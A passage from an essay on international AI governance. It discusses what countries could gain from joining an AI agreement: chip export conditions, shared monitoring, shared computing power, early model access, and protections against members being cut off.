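Chip access is a more promising reward for countries that are not competing with the United States for the lead. The United States already attaches conditions to export licences for data centre operators in some countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that checking how buyers use chips could replace some bans on whole countries, which would also increase American companies' sales. If several exporting countries set the same conditions, a buyer could not simply go to the least demanding one. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About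 AI Development* (2025) warns that such an arrangement is hard to protect against a member that later decides to break it.

### What would other countries gain?

Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, but AI can still harm them, as the Medicare breach in Australia showed. Their cooperation also matters because a country that hosts large data centres could become a refuge for developers avoiding other countries' rules.

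Trager and colleagues propose letting smaller states ask the international organisation to monitor companies for them, so that each state wouldn't have to pay for its own expert agency. Countries already give each other similar help in aviation. After a 2016 audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there. Under the proposal, the organisation or a separate body would also share safe AI technology with members.

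Shared computing power would be a more tangible benefit. If advanced chips cost $30,000 each, 1,000 of them would cost $30 million, not counting buildings and electricity. Researchers from several countries could use them to adapt existing models to local languages and test whether safeguards work in those languages. The chips could also train a model above the EU's threshold in about ten months, so the cluster would need safety rules.

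Access to finished models would be cheaper than chips and often more useful. A hospital in Kenya could use a capable model to find flaws in its software without having its own data centre. Members of an agreement could get early access to such models for defence in return for registering their large data centres and reporting incidents. Unlike chips, access is easy to withdraw if a member breaks the rules.

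That is also a reason for members to be wary, because a developer or its government could cut them off in an unrelated dispute. The agreement could reduce this risk by listing the only grounds for cutting off a member and letting an independent panel decide whether they apply. Poorer countries would also have reason to insist on guaranteed funding, since the ozone treaty left doubt about whether they could make richer members pay.
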